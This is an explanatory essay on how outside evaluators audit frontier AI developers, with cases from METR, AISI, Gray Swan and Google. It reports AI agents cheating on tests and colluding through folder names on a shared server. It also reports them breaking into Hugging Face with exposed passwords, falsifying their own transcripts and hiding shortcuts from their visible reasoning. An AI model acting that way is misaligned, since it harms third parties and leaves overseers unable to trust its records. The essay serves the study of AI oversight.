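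He is right about the commitment. The description would not fit an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues. Security is a good reason to stop evaluators from copying a model or publishing its design, and Anthropic gives that reason for its own redactions. It is a weaker reason to limit conversations with people the company has already screened. Internal messages are a harder case because they also contain legal advice and employees' private matters, so some filtering would be fair.

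Even full access would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the pilots, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators had too few resources or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This design is particularly weak on repeatability, because another team can't repeat a test that depends on an office pass.

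### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A data-sharing agreement binds the company and the evaluator, but the evaluator also depends on employees, who must decide what they can safely tell it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an internal investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information. *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the alleged breaches involved sharing confidential information with outside safety evaluators without following established procedures. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

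*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, describes three different cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says he tried to follow the company's existing policies while it was still writing them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case, by her account, did not concern evaluators. She says that she still had access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting, and had asked the company to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

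All three deny leaking information to the press. Outsiders have too little evidence to decide between the accounts, which may be partly compatible. A company can have a rule about how staff share information while its staff honestly believe they are following accepted practice, particularly in an emergency.

Korbak and colleagues feared that the people they had worked with at OpenAI would become afraid to work openly with outside organisations, and that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors much less access. They urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and to state clearly how employees may work with external safety groups. Six weeks later, the pilots introduced some written rules for employees, including a list of who may speak to Apollo and a procedure for confirming what they tell it. These rules make it clearer what employees may do, but they permit less than the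 three researchers had hoped.

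## Evaluations of frontier AI models, from outside and from within

Outsiders have evaluated frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, with access ranging from a customer's account to eleven weeks inside the developer. The evaluators addressed somewhat different questions each time, but it is usually possible to work out what they would have missed with less access.

### With a customer's account

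In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Such a test needs little more than the access any paying customer has, so one team can run rival companies' models on the same tasks, which an evaluator working inside a single company can't easily do.

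However, an average over 25 scenarios doesn't distinguish a narrow fault, which a developer could perhaps fix quickly, from a general habit. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario. Separate results for each scenario would show the difference, but they would not explain why a model cheats or reveal whether a model with a low score had recognised the tests. Customers also can't test the models that a company keeps for itself.

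Cheating also spoils tests of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. An evaluator who can read the model's steps may notice this and discard the result, but one who sees only the final score will overestimate the model.

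### With the safeguards off

AISI has access that customers do not get when it tests models' hacking ability. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

The safeguards were off in these tests. With them on, the models might have refused some of the work, and AISI could not have told whether a model was refusing a task or was unable to do it. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who have to test the commercial version of a model face the same problem, and that limits on customers' queries may leave them with too few runs for a reliable result.

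AISI tested what the models can do, not how easily a criminal could get OpenAI's product to do it. Measuring that would require a second test with the safeguards on. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into.

An evaluator with special access may still rely mainly on evidence from the developer. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research. METR could use the model for ten business days and read its reasoning, and it ran a few tasks of its own, including one that required the model to do open-ended research and write a report. But it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the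 final text.

METR probably could not have run 212 benchmarks in ten days, so Anthropic's scores covered much more than METR could have tested itself. But METR's conclusion then depended on Anthropic having run and reported the benchmarks properly. An evaluator can partly check this by rerunning a few benchmarks chosen at random. If 20 of the 212 scores were wrong, rerunning 15 benchmarks would give about a 79% chance of including at least one with a wrong score.

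### Behind the published risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models pose little danger, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to material the public cannot see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR thought the process was much closer to rigorous outside scrutiny than earlier efforts, but warned that the practices used would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

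The later reviews suggest that METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 clearly. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. One of Anthropic's arguments relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

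The February report also shows that outsiders who judge secrecy by counting redactions can miss evidence that a company leaves out. The report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic summarised but did not publish. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

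In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

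The public wording made the threshold sound further away than Anthropic thought it might be, though it was not false. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

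METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

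METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Much of this uncertainty did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that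 development was around twice as fast as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding covered only well-specified tasks.

Inside access may have raised the headline figure less than one would expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 with one of its models, and that data on newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. But the internal models made it much harder to argue that there had been a single jump, with the arrival of the Mythos models, and no lasting change of pace. Someone who looked only at released models could have argued this.

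Access mattered more for finding the cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. An outsider could not have ruled out that explanation, because the company doesn't publish how much computing power each stage of training uses.

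Because of the redactions, readers get the measurement but little of the explanation. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could print. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine.

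METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasts, but it is also the one readers can check least, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

### A mistake in Google's training

Some faults are visible only in a company's records of how it trained a model. In October 2026, Google described one in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to its written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

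An evaluator who had only the finished model, even with its reasoning visible, might have seen fewer admissions and concluded that the model had become more honest. To discover what had happened, the evaluator would have needed records from the training run and a reason to look at them. Google deserves credit for publishing its mistake, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar mistakes companies have kept private or missed.

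Readable reasoning was also important evidence when outsiders investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work alone but did not, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did.

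The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not let anyone in. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They all downloaded software from the same internal server, and on 8 July one found that it could create folders there that the others would see. It put a request for help in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

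The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but most did not think they could use it. Based on the published paper on the benchmark, they believed that the scoring system would also read the record of their work and disqualify them if they had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the check they expected. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others.

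The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working passwords for the platform that had been left exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. By the following afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Early on 12 July the main coordinators all stopped, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

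Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In its searches, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did so.

A victim's logs, such as Hugging Face's, can establish what an intruder did but are a poor guide to its motives. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and describes the agents' aim as stealing test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring system, since many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

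### How the findings changed with the records

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and agreed with the company on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI used them internally or only tested them?
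- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did this change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The original plan was for two days of work. METR repeatedly noted in its drafts what was missing from the data, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total.

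| Visit | Agents' transcripts available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions, since the team did not know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but evidence that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete record, which showed who wrote most messages and that some agents had falsified their transcripts |

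OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much this search missed, the team took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and traced three of those to agents in the transcripts. Because the sample was small, this result is consistent with anything from about 4% to 48% coverage, but OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. The final set came from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the board's address. The team traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in that set, which suggests that it covered at least about 95% of the board's activity.

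The extra records changed the findings and made them more certain. During the third visit, the team learned that some agents had altered their own transcripts to show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the cases it saw were small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed it. The team also learned that a name it had taken for a stage of the agents' project belonged to one of the main organisers.

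If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, METR would probably have published a much vaguer report that didn't mention the falsified transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, though no rule required it to.

### What the investigation left open

The team could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the simplest kind of experiment, which was to recreate the test with only solvable tasks, or without the message board, and see whether the agents still attacked anyone. The transcripts record what the agents did in one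 set of circumstances, whereas an outsider with a customer's account can at least change one thing and try again.

The agreed questions also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse given the chance. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and had broken further into the company's own systems after 13 July. The scope excluded both, along with OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype.

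As a result, the report explains the benchmark's role in the incident much better than the role of training. OpenAI itself had asked for the question about the benchmark to be included. There is no evidence that it meant to shift the blame, and the answer is useful because the impossible tasks clearly encouraged the agents to cheat. But many programs are given impossible tasks and don't attack another company, and the investigators could not establish why these agents did.

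The team also relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days. About 5% of the agents on the message board had also run on Sol. METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled it, although it saw no specific sign of this.

Ordinary mistakes were a clearer problem. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. When one of them submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans relies largely on Sol's searches, so it is less certain than the message count.

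OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI had also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser. Goyal and colleagues call METR's work the sole external investigation of the incident and cite its limits as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have.

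### The case for deeper access

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would reduce both kinds of error. Evaluators could find dangerous abilities that ordinary queries miss, and with more time they could also repeat and correct tests that had made a model look more dangerous than it was. Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers may also need fewer runs to get a precise estimate. Governments and customers would have more reason to believe a company's claims if outsiders knew exactly how the company had tested them.

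The three proposed levels described earlier each combine access to the model, information about it and time. Real evaluations don't always fit one level. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had an exceptional amount of information, no access to the main model and six days. At Anthropic it had eleven weeks and extensive internal data, but according to Lorica it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Reporting access, information and time separately would be more informative than giving such evaluations a single level.

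Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first of their four "AI Assurance Levels", auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to be the minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

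By this standard, METR's investigation at OpenAI drew on broader data than the first level but still relied on the company's word on several points. For example, OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts. METR saw no sign of redaction but could not search OpenAI's systems itself to confirm this.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its products, because a model can do harm before the company releases it. They published this proposal in January 2026, six months before a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release took part in an attack on another company. Auditors examining only OpenAI's products would have had no reason to look at that prototype. The attack is probably the strongest evidence for the proposal, although auditing the whole company would not necessarily have prevented it.

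Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such evaluations and would benefit from more access, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic, which has the opposite interest in some respects, also says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

### Reasons for caution

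Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving evaluators access can leak secrets. An evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to infer its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who can train the model, or use it without safeguards, learns things that would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by letting evaluators run white-box tests without downloading the model, and by using temporary accounts, secure document rooms and records of who opened what. Other industries already use many of these methods. But some of the technical tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models, and a log of evaluators' activity may let the company see what the evaluators are testing.

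Evaluators can also become too close to the companies they assess. When METR drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack and negotiated the redactions, besides needing good relationships with AI companies, it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. If a harsh report makes companies keep the next incident private, the public may learn less overall, but a report softened for that reason is less useful to readers.

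A small number of people do most of this work. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested Claude Mythos 5.1, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and estimated Anthropic's rate of progress. The last two projects overlapped in August. Any blind spot in METR's methods could affect much of what the public knows about these companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, but in a field this small, these could exclude some of the people who know most about the models.

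Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. The two groups can check each other to some extent. Outside auditors can repeat a test on a released model to see whether an embedded evaluator's account is plausible, but they cannot do this for internal models.

Brookings has pointed out that access to a system is not itself evidence about it. OpenAI, for example, had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, while the attack was under way, yet The Decoder reports that it took OpenAI at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. More access would not have helped, because OpenAI already had full access. Someone had to look in the right place, and outsiders who are given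 internal access have the same problem and usually less time.

### How far the comparison with hospitals holds

In the Hugging Face investigation, as in the hospital studies, records of real cases revealed something that invented queries were unlikely to uncover. A customer could have put thousands of questions to GPT-5.6 Sol without learning that agents would organise an attack through folder names. The findings in both also depended on which records were examined. Epic's first sepsis model looked accurate until researchers excluded scores produced after treatment had begun, and METR misunderstood parts of the attack until OpenAI stopped selecting transcripts by signs of intrusion.

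The comparison is weaker on who could consent to an audit. The hospital that opened its files on Optum's score did not need Optum's help. OpenAI built the prototype, ran the agents, kept the transcripts and decided who could see them, so only OpenAI could have agreed to an audit.

Researchers may be able to get some records without going through the developer. Many businesses use frontier models in their own products and keep records of what the models did. Like a hospital that has bought a risk score, they could share those records with researchers if their contracts allow it. A victim may also have records, as Hugging Face did, and METR used its published timeline for some of the technical details. Neither source covers what a developer does with a model it has never released.

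A more basic difference is that hospital algorithms can be checked against patient outcomes. Thousands of patients in the Optum and Epic studies fell ill, so the researchers could count how many the scores had missed. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI have not happened, but their absence is only limited evidence that they are unlikely. If a model causes no catastrophe in *m* independent uses, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one per use is roughly 3/*m*. A million uses without a catastrophe would therefore be consistent with a risk of three in a million per use, which would mean about 3,000 catastrophes over a billion uses. The next model may behave differently, and then this limit would not apply to it.

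Evaluators use indirect evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, signs of deception and near misses. The attack on Hugging Face is valuable evidence partly because it happened. But to infer the risk of a catastrophe from it, an evaluator needs a theory of how such an attack would lead to one. The hospital researchers didn't need such a theory, because the patients' illnesses were already recorded in the files.

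Frontier models can also interfere with the evidence. A sepsis model's alerts may influence what doctors write down, but the model can't edit a patient's notes. The agents at OpenAI repeatedly tried to change the records of their own behaviour, and some succeeded on a small scale. An auditor of such agents has to ask whether the company handed over honest records and whether the agents altered them. METR found no sign of extensive tampering, but accepts that it might not have been able to detect a sufficiently good forgery from the transcripts.

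Finally, the findings of hospital audits stay valid longer, and the audits are easier to repeat. Researchers in Michigan, Houston and elsewhere tested the same Epic model over several years, whereas OpenAI had made its prototype inaccessible before METR began its work. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a frontier system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want each report to state the conditions under which it remains valid. METR's estimate for Anthropic will need repeating soon, and only Anthropic can let someone repeat it with the same data.
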